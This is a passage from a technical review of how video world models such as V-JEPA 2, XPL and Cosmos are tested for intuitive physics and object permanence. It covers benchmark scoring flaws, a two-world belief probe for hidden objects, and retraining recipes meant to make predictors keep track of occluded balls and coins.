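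This also weakens the explicative test for continuity. An agent that only predicts would expect the ball to appear in the window, so an empty window would surprise it in all three settings. It would be right in the explicative setting without considering a second ball, so a high score there is not evidence of explanation. The hypothetical setting is the important one for this scene, and Dai and colleagues say XPL can't handle it.

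Fixed identities do not explain why PLATO did better, though, because the two models shared the same object encoder and the same kind of input. One untested possibility is that filling in the hidden ball makes XPL do worse here. XPL completes a smooth path past the window, while PLATO has no such path. XPL's s_dyn therefore stays low in the impossible video, and only the few frames with an empty window count as evidence that it is impossible.

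### What a score of 50% can hide

A model can average 50% by assigning both videos equal surprise, by choosing at random, or by assigning much lower surprise to the rebound in half the scenes and to the straight path in the other half. The scoring rule treats these cases alike because it uses only the sign of the difference in surprise between the two videos. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that even a marginal difference decides a pair.

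Xu and Cai give an example of how small that difference can be. In one pair of PLATO's test videos, a V-JEPA model's average error was 0.000739 higher for the impossible video, which counts as a correct answer. But in the patches where the violation was visible, the error was 0.0318 lower for the impossible video, a difference about 43 times as large in the wrong direction.

The rule can also penalise a model that understands the hypothetical setting. Suppose an agent has learned that a cube stands behind one wall in five, and measures surprise as the negative logarithm of an event's probability, as ADEPT does. A rebound then has a surprise of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and a ball that rolls through has −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The agent can explain both events, but it assigns the rebound a higher surprise, so it scores 0% instead of 50%. The ideal score is 50% only if the two explanations are equally likely,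 or if the surprise score ignores how likely they are.

Reporting the size of the differences in surprise would help distinguish a model that explains from one that guesses. The difference between the two videos should be much smaller in the hypothetical setting than in the explicative one if the model explains, but about equally large in both if it guesses.

### Training on almost the same scenes

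X-VoE doesn't restrict what a model trains on, but Dai and colleagues trained all three models on scenes that differ from the test mainly in when the wall rises. Even that difference disappears in the predictive setting. A model could do well there because the possible video resembles its training data and the impossible one doesn't, so high predictive scores are weak evidence of general physical knowledge.

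The permanence scene allows a more specific shortcut, because its training videos always contain three cubes. A model that had learned only that videos end with three cubes would register high surprise whenever the wall rose to show fewer, and so would score 100% in the predictive setting. It would score about 50% in the hypothetical setting, where both videos end with three cubes. These are the ideal scores, but the model would have reached them without tracking any cube behind the wall. Testing with two or four cubes would reveal this shortcut.

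Dai and colleagues describe XPL's behaviour as close to human common sense, but they compared the models with ideal scores rather than with people's judgments of the same videos. They list the narrow range of scenes as a limitation.

### Later models

No model newer than XPL appears to have a published score on X-VoE. The best-known later tests of video world models use other benchmarks. *Back to the Features*, for example, tested DINO-world on the three benchmarks that Garrido and colleagues used for V-JEPA. So it is unknown whether a model trained on natural video would show any sign of explaining the hidden causes in X-VoE's scenes.

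Dai and colleagues have put X-VoE's training and test videos online, 53.4 gigabytes in all. V-JEPA has trouble with long occlusions. In one IntPhys 2 scene that required looking back almost 200 frames, Bordes and colleagues found that its measured surprise was no higher when a ball failed to reappear. But XPL's version of an X-VoE video has only 15 frames, so length isn't an obstacle to testing V-JEPA on it. Xu and Cai fitted PLATO's 15-frame videos into V-JEPA's 16-frame window by repeating the last frame, and the same should work for X-VoE.

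A model that only predicts forwards could also be given the explicative test, without having to reconstruct the past. When the wall rises in the blocking scene, the cube should be less surprising to the model if the ball rebounded than if it appeared to roll straight through. Measuring prediction error only in the patches that show the cube would exclude errors in predicting the ball, whose final position differs between the two cases.

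## Reading the hidden object out of the model directly

Xie and Alanwar designed the belief probe for frozen video models. It examines the model's prediction while the object is still hidden, and only at the place where the object should be. A surprise score, by contrast, can't register a hidden object until the camera shows what happened to it.

### Two worlds that differ in one region

Xie and Alanwar render two versions of each scene, which they call worlds. In both, a ball moves along a straight line while up to four rectangles drift above it. At a chosen frame, the ball vanishes in one world and keeps going in the other. The worlds are otherwise identical, so they differ only inside the strip that the ball would cross.

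The program hides the strip by removing its tokens from the encoder's input from the chosen frame onwards. Nothing in the scene covers the ball, so the correct prediction is either the ball or the background, never a screen.

The test then takes four steps:

1. The encoder processes the visible tokens of a 32-frame window, which begins four frames before the ball is hidden.
2. The predictor fills in the missing tokens.
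3. The encoder separately processes each complete world, which gives two sets of reference embeddings for the same tokens.
4. For every pair of frames, the program takes the tokens around the ball's expected position and measures which reference the prediction is nearer to.

If ẑ is the prediction, the scene counts as "present" when

‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ < ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁

and as "absent" otherwise. Xie and Alanwar use 60 scenes for each time point, combining four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random seeds. The result is the percentage of scenes that count as present, not a probability held by the model. Near 50%, its 95% margin of error is 13 percentage points either way.

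A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close the call was, so they also compute a signed distance:

e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

A positive e means the prediction is nearer to the world with the ball. Suppose the two references are 100 units apart, and the prediction is 147 units from the empty world and 150 from the one with the ball. Then e is −0.03, and the scene narrowly counts as absent. Most of the 147 units come from errors unrelated to the ball.

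### What a model without memory would score

A model that retains no information about the ball won't necessarily score at the chance level of 50%. It will score near 0% if it fills the strip with background, and it could score well above that if its predictions are biased towards objects. Xie and Alanwar therefore compare the main result with three others.

In the first case, the program never draws the ball but removes the same tokens, so any "present" outputs must come from bias. In the second case, a ball on the same line leaves the frame exactly when the strip disappears. The model has then received frames showing a ball, but nothing in them suggests that the ball is in the strip. This case separates memory of the hidden ball from a general expectation that there is a ball somewhere.

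The third comparison replaces the predictor's output with the encoder's embeddings of the same patches from the last visible pair of frames. This gives the score of a model that always predicts no change.

### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

The table shows the percentage of scenes that count as present for the released V-JEPA 2 with the ViT-H encoder. Time zero is the start of the first pair of hidden frames.

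| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

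The moving ball no longer affects the decision after a single pair of frames. The percentages were the same whether the ball left the frame or was never drawn. ViT-L fell from 58% to 0% over the same interval, and the larger ViT-g fell from 98% to 17%, so a bigger encoder doesn't solve the problem.

The ball's motion can't be the whole explanation. At 24 pixels a second, the ball moves only 6.4 pixels in 0.27 seconds, less than half the width of a patch. A model that left the ball where it was last visible would still pass, as the copy does. Uncertainty about the ball's position doesn't explain the result either. The largest ball is 64 pixels wide, so a second after it disappears, its positions if it had stopped and if it had kept moving still overlap by more than half. Yet from 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept the largest moving ball in only 2% of scenes and the smallest in 3%.

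Xie and Alanwar added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last visible. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction was nearest to the world without a ball in 60% to 97% of decisions, so the model wasn't just losing track of the ball's motion. Rendering the scenes at up to 30 frames per second instead of 7.5 extended ViT-H's memory only to about 0.27 seconds.

From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept a stationary ball in an average of 41% of scenes, compared with 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. The control never exceeded 7% over that period, so the trained predictor evidently has some memory. But it retained less than the copy, a program that repeats the last view, which averaged 97% to 98%.

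Xie and Alanwar left the strip visible in the last four frames, with the moving ball in it, so that the model could interpolate between two sightings. This hardly helped, changing only the result for the last hidden pair of frames, from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill each gap mostly from whatever is next to it.

### A ball inside a closed box

In another set of scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, either moves with it or stays still, and then opens. The program removes the tokens where the ball should appear when the box opens.

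| | Hidden 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.00 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving box | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary box | 5% | 3% | 17% | 8% |
| Copy of the closed moving box's embeddings | 37% | 35% | 30% | 28% |

ViT-H almost always loses track of the ball, even when the box doesn't move. The last row should be interpreted more cautiously than the copies in the first table, because even a perfect copy of the closed box's embeddings is usually classified as "absent". A closed box with a ball in it looks different from an open one with a ball in it, so a model can't pass this test just by preserving its last view.

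### How information can be decodable but unused

The encoder retains information about the ball after the box closes. Xie and Alanwar trained a linear classifier to tell from the encoder's embeddings of the closed box whether there was a ball inside. It was right 91% to 100% of the time throughout the 3.5 seconds after the box closed, although the box looks the same from outside with or without the ball.

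The encoder can do this because it processes the whole window at once, so an embedding of the closed box can include information from an earlier frame that shows the ball entering. The encoder does not carry a memory forward over time, so this information would be lost once the earlier frames had left the window.

The predictor receives these embeddings, so it has what it needs to predict a ball when the box opens. Different ways of reading its output give very different results:

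| What the program examines | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's embeddings of the closed box | Classifier trained on them | 91–100% correct |
| Predictor's output as the box opens | Nearer of the two worlds | 0–5% present |
| Predictor's output as the box opens | Classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings of the two worlds | 0–2% present |
| Predictor's output as the box opens | Classifier trained on the output itself | 99–100% correct |

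In the third row, a trained classifier also fails to find the ball in the predictor's output when it looks for what the encoder would produce for a visible ball. This rules out the objection that a trained classifier is simply a better instrument than a distance. But the fourth row shows that the output differs from what it would be if there had never been a ball.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a visible ball and 0 for background, and the second has no fixed meaning.

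| Scene | Predictor's output | Nearer world |
|---|---|---|
| A ball went into the box | (0.2, 0.5) | Absent |
| The box was always empty | (0.1, 0.0) | Absent |

A classifier trained on these outputs can use the second number to tell the two scenes apart perfectly, even though the model has not predicted a ball. Any component that identifies a ball by a first number near 1 will treat both scenes as empty.

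*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) makes a related point about studies that find more knowledge inside a model than in its output. If a model computes its output from certain internal activations, a classifier may do better on the activations only because the information is easier to extract there. Ghorbani tested this on models that generate human movement. With equally flexible and well-tuned classifiers, adding the internal activations to the model's own estimate of the finished movement improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. Early in generation, the activations did improve predictions of how fast a jumping body would fall, raising the variance explained from 35% to 43% in one model.

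By this standard, V-JEPA 2's predictor retains some trace of the ball, but it does not represent the ball in the form that the encoder uses, which is the form the predictor is trained to produce.

The encoder isn't always so reliable. When Xie and Alanwar digitally placed a coin on a real person's palm, a classifier found it in the hand's embeddings 75% to 89% of the time while the hand was open, but only 56% to 59% of the time after it closed. In that case, much of the information about the coin never reaches the predictor.

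### The trace that remains

The signed distance e is sometimes so close to zero that a small change in it greatly changes the percentage. For the moving ball, ViT-H's average e fell from +0.014 at first to −0.030 after 0.27 seconds, and the percentage fell from 92% to 0%. Even then, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball than it would have been without any memory, since e was −0.094 when the ball had never been drawn.

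Errors unrelated to the ball pull e towards zero, which makes its size hard to interpret. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measure how far the prediction has moved along the line from the empty world to the one with the ball:

α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which the program takes after averaging the embeddings over the region. An α of 0 matches the empty world and an α of 1 matches the world with the ball. Errors at right angles to the line do not change α.

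| Moving ball | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.87 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Never drawn | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Copy of last view | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The hidden ball leaves a trace throughout, but α stays below the midpoint of 0.5, so the ball counts as absent in most scenes. A ball that had left the frame gave α values of 0.15 to 0.19, so the trace reflects the hidden position, not just the ball's earlier appearance. For a stationary ball, α stayed between 0.44 and 0.57, consistent with the mixed decisions. For a ball inside a moving box, α fell from 0.35 to 0.16, by which time the control was at 0.12.

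One possible reason for the trace is uncertainty. V-JEPA 2 learns by minimising absolute error, which favours the more likely outcome. If the model treats an empty strip as somewhat more likely than a ball, its prediction should lie on the empty side without matching the empty world exactly. The trace could equally be a remnant that has no effect on the model's predictions. Xie and Alanwar suggest running the probe on a model trained with known probabilities, which would show how α and the decision relate to what a model has inferred.

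### Hiding most of the frame

V-JEPA 2's training masks cover the same area in every frame and hide about 90% of the picture. The main test instead hides a strip only from a certain frame onwards and leaves most of the picture visible.

Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a block in every frame and let the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. They then repeated the test, also removing 90% of the remaining tokens except those showing the ball's approach.

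| Encoder | Rest visible, 0.27 s | Rest visible, 0.80 s | 90% hidden, 0.27 s | 90% hidden, 0.80 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 8% | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| ViT-H | 52% | 22% | 87% | 87% |
| ViT-g | 33% | 23% | 18% | 2% |

When most of the frame was hidden, the moving ball could still be read out of ViT-H for 1.1 seconds, while the control was at about 2% after the first pair of frames. ViT-H can therefore use the ball's past. It apparently does so when it has little other information, and otherwise fills the gap from neighbouring patches at the same moment. Training with tube masks could encourage this behaviour, but that explanation is incomplete because ViT-L and ViT-g were trained with the same kind of mask and didn't improve.

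The exception matters less in practice than it might seem, because a robot's camera shows everything in view except objects hidden behind others. This is closer to the condition in which all three encoders lose the ball.

### VideoMAE and Cosmos

For VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, the program compares the reconstructed patches with the pixels of each world. The large version kept a ball with a radius of 32 pixels in 93% of scenes at 0.27 seconds and 13% at 0.53 seconds. It kept a ball with a radius of 16 pixels in only 13% of scenes at 0.27 seconds, and VideoMAE never reconstructed balls smaller than that. The base versions kept almost nothing, as one would expect from VideoMAE's training.

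Cosmos-Predict1 needs a different test because it predicts tokens in order. Xie and Alanwar give it the video up to the moment a box opens, then compare the probabilities it assigns to tokens that show a ball in the box and tokens that show an empty box. They use only the first chunk of tokens that differs between the two versions, because the model predicts later chunks with the answer already in its input.

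Tokens that show a ball are harder to predict than tokens that show a plain box, which biases the comparison towards "empty". They correct for this by subtracting the result for a control:

memory = [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the main scene − [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the control

Values are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a positive value is evidence of memory. Each row of the table is an average over 30 scenes.

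| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame | Scenes above zero in the last comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

In the last control, where the ball rolls out of the picture, Cosmos predicts a ball in the moving box at least as strongly as when the ball is hidden there. A ball in the input video makes Cosmos more likely to predict one somewhere, and this accounts for the whole effect in the moving box, so the effect isn't evidence that Cosmos remembers the hidden ball. Only the stationary box shows an effect beyond this. Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for why the moving box's result after 2.13 seconds is clearly below zero.

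Cosmos did best with an object that stayed still, as its training would suggest. Both Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 failed with carried objects. The sizes of their scores aren't comparable, because one test measures probabilities and the other distances. Cosmos also received smaller frames than those it was trained on.

### What the probe hasn't been tried on

All of these hidden-ball results come from one renderer, with one line of motion, one speed, patterned backgrounds and rigid boxes. In the main test, the model sees the ball for only about half a second before it disappears. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the two-world test on real footage of objects going behind things. In their nearest attempt, with coins added to real hands, they found no useful memory in the released ViT-H. When the hand reopened, 36% of scenes counted as containing the coin if it had been there all along, 42% if it had been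 taken away before the hand closed, and 33% if there had never been one.

They also didn't test a model with an explicit memory, such as a slot model, so it is unclear how high a model that does keep track of hidden objects would score. One candidate for such a test is *HERA* (2026), which adds a memory to a frozen V-JEPA 2 predictor and raises its accuracy on IntPhys 2 from 52.57% to 54.35%.

### Reading physics instead of an object

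Other researchers have trained classifiers on the internal activations of video models, usually to tell possible videos from impossible ones. These studies cover more models and more varied scenes than the belief probe does, but classifying a whole video as possible or impossible doesn't show whether the model represented an object while it was hidden.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, linear classifiers trained on V-JEPA 2's early layers performed close to chance on IntPhys. Accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, then declined towards the output. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found that physically possible and impossible videos were also partly separable in the middle layers of video-generation models. Xie and Alanwar could still read the contents of the box from V-JEPA 2's final encoder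 embeddings, so the decline towards the output may not explain why its predictor loses the ball.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* counts an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible videos score above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. Under this rule, V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4% in one of three training runs, using a classifier that combines information across time. Its average across the three runs was 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points on a test set of only 51 scenes. VideoMAE averaged 73.9%.

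The study also tested what the classifiers relied on. Training them on randomly assigned labels reduced accuracy to between 8% and 20%, so their flexibility alone didn't explain their success. Replacing each video with a single repeated frame also reduced accuracy sharply. But shuffling the frames didn't change V-JEPA 2.1's score of 60.8%, so this result didn't depend on the order of events. Shuffling should have lowered the score if the classifier was following an object behind a screen.

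### Whether the model builds the information or uses it

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* examines diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise step by step. The paper runs this process backwards, from a real video to noise, and trains linear classifiers on the activations along the way. On average across IntPhys and InfLevel, the classifiers judged 81.27% of individual videos correctly for WAN-1.3B, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 with ViT-L. Linear classifiers trained on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input performed at chance, so the paper concludes that the models construct the information the classifiers use.

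Ghorbani found that some of the information was already in the input. A linear classifier can't respond to the size of a change if increases and decreases cancel out. Taking the absolute difference between successive frames solves this without any training, and it raised accuracy within IntPhys pairs from 50–54% to 78%. The diffusion model may make the information easier to read, but a linear classifier's chance performance didn't prove that the input lacked it.

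The abrupt change in rendering noise in many of IntPhys's impossible videos complicates both findings. Both a measure of frame-to-frame change and a classifier trained on a model's activations could detect it. The same problem affects an experiment in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that blocked V-JEPA 2's attention between tokens less than about a second apart in the layers where accuracy jumps. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while still-image classification accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The encoder evidently has to compare nearby frames to tell possible videos from impossible ones, but it would also need to do this to detect the change in noise.

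To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and observe the effect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* adds noise to one layer of WAN at a time while the model generates a video. Disturbing early layers, especially the third to fifth, reduced the video's plausibility most, although the information was easiest to read around layer 22. The layer where a classifier scores best may therefore have little influence on the video. This evidence is indirect because the study judged plausibility with its own classifiers.

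Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, intervened more precisely. They trained linear probes to recover speed, direction, momentum and gravity from three video generators, using 200 simulated videos for each type of scene. The probes worked better on the tokens on and around the object, 1% to 2% of the total, than on an average of all tokens. Some of these tokens also contained information about other moments. In Wan 2.1, a probe could estimate a ball's speed after a collision from tokens covering the time before it, with 80% of the accuracy it had on the later tokens. The same kind of mixing across time makes it possible to infer what went into a closed box from V-JEPA 2's embedding of the box.

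They then added the direction found by a probe to the model's activations, and the ball in the generated video rolled the other way. This is good evidence that the model uses this information, at least for a ball in plain view. The equivalent test for a hidden object would be to change the part of a closed box's embedding that indicates a ball, then check whether a ball appears in the prediction when the box opens.

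## Retraining a predictor to keep hidden objects

After a ball is put in a box and the box is closed, V-JEPA 2's encoder retains information about what went in, but its predictor doesn't predict the ball when the box opens. Training the predictor further might therefore fix this without changing the encoder. Xie and Alanwar tried five training recipes, some of which also train the encoder.

| Recipe | What trains | Video | Training masks | Steps |
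|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial masks | Predictor (ViT-H) | 59,000 clips of hands and robot arms | 50% temporally-partial, 30% causal, 20% tube | 20,000 |
| Synthetic containers | Predictor (all three sizes) | Rendered scenes with a ball and a box | Mostly the inside of the box after it opens | 3,000 |
| Single mask kind | Predictor (ViT-H) | Similar rendered scenes | Tube, temporally-partial or causal only | 3,000 |
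| Continued pretraining | Encoder and predictor (ViT-L) | The 59,000 clips, or 2,435 internet clips | Tube only, or a mixture | 16,000 |
| Coin in a hand | Encoder and predictor (ViT-H) | Real hands, rendered boxes and natural video | The hand after it reopens, plus a mixture | 8,000 |

Both recipes use little training compared with the original. Assran and colleagues used 3,072 clips in each step of the original training. The container recipe uses 36,000 scenes, equivalent to about 12 of those steps, and continued pretraining uses 384,000 clips, equivalent to about 125.

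The predictor-only recipes also change the loss. For each number in a predicted embedding, it is

|ẑ − z| / b + log b

where b is a scale that the network outputs for each token. A larger b makes errors cheaper where the target is uncertain, and the log b term discourages the network from making b large everywhere.

### Tube masks carry a moving ball

Continued pretraining changed ViT-L's results on the belief probe, given here as the share of scenes in which the prediction was nearer to the world with the ball:

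| Training | Moving ball, 0.27 s | 0.80 s | 1.33 s | Stationary ball, 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0% | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| Tube masks, hands and robots, run 1 | 97% | 90% | 52% | 28% |
| Tube masks, hands and robots, run 2 | 100% | 82% | 48% | 37% |
| Tube masks, internet clips | 93% | 90% | 80% | 15% |
| Mask mixture, hands and robots | 98% | 32% | 15% | 100% |

With tube masks, the moving ball stayed at or above 50% for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. This fits what the training rewards, since a moving object is often visible as it enters and leaves the masked block, but one that stays inside the block is never visible.

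But the released model also learned with tube masks, and it loses the moving ball, so something else in the new training must matter. Xie and Alanwar suggest it could be the clip length, the share of the frame hidden, the restarted slow copy of the encoder or the number of clips, but they didn't vary these one at a time. Frame rate may also matter. Assran and colleagues trained the released model at 4 frames per second, while the new training ran at 7.5, the same rate as the main probe. The released models' probe results cover 7.5, 15 and 30 frames per second, but not 4.

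The prediction may also include the ball but in the wrong place. In 45%, 27% and 72% of scenes in the three tube-mask runs, the prediction after 0.8 seconds was nearest to the world where the ball keeps rolling. In the run with 27%, it was more often nearest to the world where the ball had stopped (57%).

### Partial masks freeze it

Masks that begin partway through a clip have the opposite strength, preserving the ball better than its motion. After training with the partial-mask recipe, ViT-H kept a stationary ball in at least 90% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds and in most scenes until the end of the window. It kept a moving ball in 95% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and 57% at 1.07 seconds. By 0.8 seconds, the prediction was nearest to a stopped ball in 77% of scenes and to a rolling one in 18%. The percentage for the moving ball falls partly because the probe tests the position the ball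 should have reached, and a ball predicted to have stopped is not there.

These masks hide an object only after the model has seen it, and training on absolute error pushes the predictor towards the most likely outcome. If most objects in the video stay where they were, the predictor learns to repeat what it last saw, which is correct for a cup on a table but wrong for a rolling ball. The ViT-L mixture, which also included temporally-partial masks, had the same effect, with the prediction nearest to a stopped ball in 82% of scenes.

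The outcome depends on the training scenes as well as the mask, as the single-mask recipe shows. In its rendered scenes, an object that enters a hidden block keeps moving, so every kind of mask rewards continuing the motion. All three versions of the recipe carried a moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds. All three, including the one trained only with tube masks, also kept a stationary ball in 77% to 100% of scenes. What tube masks reward doesn't explain why that version kept a stationary ball, so training on these rendered scenes must have some other effect.

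### Containers in 3,000 steps

Each single-mask version kept a ball inside a box in at most 18% of scenes. Natural video rarely shows a container closing over an object, moving, and opening again within a few seconds. The container recipe supplies this event. The ball enters the box, misses it, goes in and comes back out, or never appears. The mask hides the inside of the box after it opens, so the correct target depends on what happened before the box closed.

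| Ball in a moving box | Hidden 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.00 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ViT-H | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| After partial masks on natural video | 30% | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| After synthetic containers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The retrained predictor had learned to use evidence that the encoder already provided. It hadn't simply learned to put a ball in every box, since it gave 0% when the box had never held a ball and when the ball had left the frame.

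A score of 100% is still weak evidence that the predictor has learned how containment works. The training scenes come from the same renderer as the test and use the same kind of rigid box, and the training mask requires the same prediction as the probe. With natural video behind the rendered objects, the score fell from 97% after 0.53 seconds to 85% after 2.93 seconds. This is encouraging, but the ball and box were the same as before.

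The container-trained predictor also kept predicting the ball after later frames showed that it was gone. In another test, the ball vanished in the open, and the last four frames showed an empty strip where it should have been. With these frames, the percentage at 0.8 seconds fell from 63% to 5% for the predictor trained with partial masks, but the container-trained predictor still gave 65% to 100% until 1.6 seconds. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe what it learned as a prior, meaning an expectation that the model applies to a scene. A robot using such a predictor could keep planning around an object after the camera has shown that it is gone.

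### What raised the IntPhys score

The container recipe also raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. IntPhys uses a different renderer and many of its videos involve occlusion, so the gain looks like independent confirmation. To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar removed the container masks and trained three control versions. Objects moved normally in the first, and nothing moved in the second. In the third, the program redrew every object at a random position in each frame, so only the background persisted.

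| Training on rendered scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, minimum rule | Moving ball kept at 1.07 s | Ball kept in a moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | 0–5% |
| With container masks | 93.3% | 91.4% | Not reported | 100% |
| No container masks, objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | At most 30% |
| No container masks, nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | At most 30% |
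| No container masks, objects jump | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | At most 30% |

Handling containment did not measurably improve the benchmark score. Versions of the predictor that usually lost a ball in a box scored as well as the one that always kept it. The version trained on motionless scenes scored nearly as well as the one trained on moving objects, although it was far worse at keeping a moving ball.

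Comparing the control versions gives a rough division of the gain, in percentage points:

| Change in training | Two context frames | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| From no extra training to scenes with jumping objects | +4.5 | +21.0 |
| From jumping objects to motionless ones | +5.1 | −0.4 |
| From motionless objects to moving ones | +0.5 | +2.7 |

The jumping scenes don't reward following an object, so the gain from them probably comes from adapting to rendered images. With two context frames, this adaptation accounts for just under half of the 10.1-point improvement, and objects that stay in place account for most of the rest. Under the minimum rule, adaptation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The kinds of learning that improve the benchmark score therefore depend on how the errors are combined.

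This division is still imperfect, because training on objects that jump in every frame could make a jump in a test video less surprising, which would lower the continuity score and hide some of the benefit of adaptation. The jumping scenes account for an even larger share of the two-frame gain for the other encoder sizes, which have only one run per version. ViT-g rose from 54.2% to 70.0% with jumping objects and to 77.5% with moving ones. ViT-L rose from 61.4% to 66.7% with jumping objects and to 67.8% with moving ones.

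The new loss doesn't explain the improvement. Training only the part of the network that outputs b gave 82.8%, while scoring the container-trained predictor with the original absolute error gave 92.8%. But these scores all come from the original IntPhys clips, where an abrupt change in rendering noise can identify the impossible video. Xie and Alanwar report no scores on the corrected version. On IntPhys 2, the container-trained ViT-H scored 51.2% to 54.2%, no better than the released model's 52.8% to 54.0%.

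The control versions also show a limit of the belief probe. Like the other two, the version trained on jumping objects kept a stationary ball in 88% to 100% of scenes, even though no object in its training scenes persisted from one frame to the next. On this renderer, a high result for a stationary ball can therefore come from adapting to the images and copying the last view.

### A coin in a closed hand

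The released encoder loses most of the information about a coin once a real hand closes over it, and retraining the predictor can't recover that information. Xie and Alanwar therefore trained the encoder as well, after an attempt to retrain only the predictor revealed another problem.

In that attempt, either the coin was in the hand when it closed or there had never been a coin. In both cases, whether a coin had appeared earlier was enough to predict whether one would appear when the hand reopened. Tests in which the coin was on the palm at first but gone before the hand closed revealed that the predictor had learned this shortcut. The table shows how often its prediction for the reopened hand was closer to a hand with a coin than to one without.

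| Training | Coin in the hand | Coin taken away first | Never a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only, two outcomes | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoder too, two outcomes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Encoder too, three outcomes | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Encoder too, three outcomes and synthetic boxes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A stronger encoder didn't remove the shortcut. Adding the third outcome made the shortcut unreliable, because the model could no longer determine the answer from an early view of the coin. It now had to use what happened to the coin just before the hand closed.

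The final recipe used 908 hand closings, and two training runs both gave the same result as the last row. After this training, a classifier could detect the coin from the closed hand's embeddings 74% to 85% of the time, up from 59%. But the test contained only eight hand closings, and the coin had been taken away in three of them. A model that guessed would get all three right one time in eight. On four closings by two people who weren't in the training video, one run detected the coin 75% of the time and the other 100%, and both were right in the two cases where it had been taken away.

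The results were less favourable in the larger test, which used 39 hand closings from filmed magic tricks. Both runs predicted a coin in 56% of cases when it was in the hand and in 26% when there had never been one. When the coin had been taken away, one run predicted it in 38% of cases and the other in 42%. The hand stayed closed for at most 0.6 seconds in all of these tests.

This training also lowered the IntPhys scores to 27.2% and 30.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model was usually more surprised by the possible videos than by the impossible ones. Choosing the best context length raised the scores only to 42.8% and 47.8%. Xie and Alanwar don't identify the cause. The drop shows that the training changed much more than the model's response to coins. It doesn't show that the model became worse at remembering hidden objects, because IntPhys scores don't track the belief probe's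 results.

### Choosing data, masks and controls

The part of the model to train should depend on where the information is lost. If a classifier can read the hidden object from the encoder's embeddings, as with the box, training the predictor alone may be enough, and it leaves the embeddings unchanged for other uses. If the embeddings already lack the information, as with the coin, the encoder has to change, which is more likely to harm the model's other abilities.

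Training then has to use masks and video that reward the behaviour the model lacks. Natural video with tube masks suits moving objects, and temporally-partial masks suit stationary ones. Mixing them doesn't necessarily combine their strengths, since the ViT-L model trained on a mixture lost most of its ability to track a moving ball while it was hidden. Results from the rendered scenes suggest that varied motion in the video may help more than adjusting the mix of masks. Withholding the end of the clip may also reduce accuracy when a model is trained from scratch. When Bardes and colleagues limited the visible context to the first 12 of 16 frames, accuracy on Something-Something fell from 67.4% to 63.6%.

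Training a predictor to track objects in containers requires scenes in which the same early view can lead to different outcomes. The object should sometimes stay inside, sometimes leave before the container closes and sometimes never have been there. Adding clips that end by showing that a place is empty could also teach the predictor to stop predicting an object that isn't there, although nobody has tested this for containers.

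The most useful control is a model trained on the same images without the regularity that the repair is supposed to teach. The jumping objects provide this control. *HERA*, which adds a memory to V-JEPA 2, instead freezes the original model and trains only three million new parameters. This limits general adaptation to the training video, but the new parameters can still adapt to it. *HERA* therefore compares its design with five other memory designs trained on the same data. The best of these scored 53.56% on IntPhys 2, getting only four fewer of the 506 pairs correct than the proposed design.

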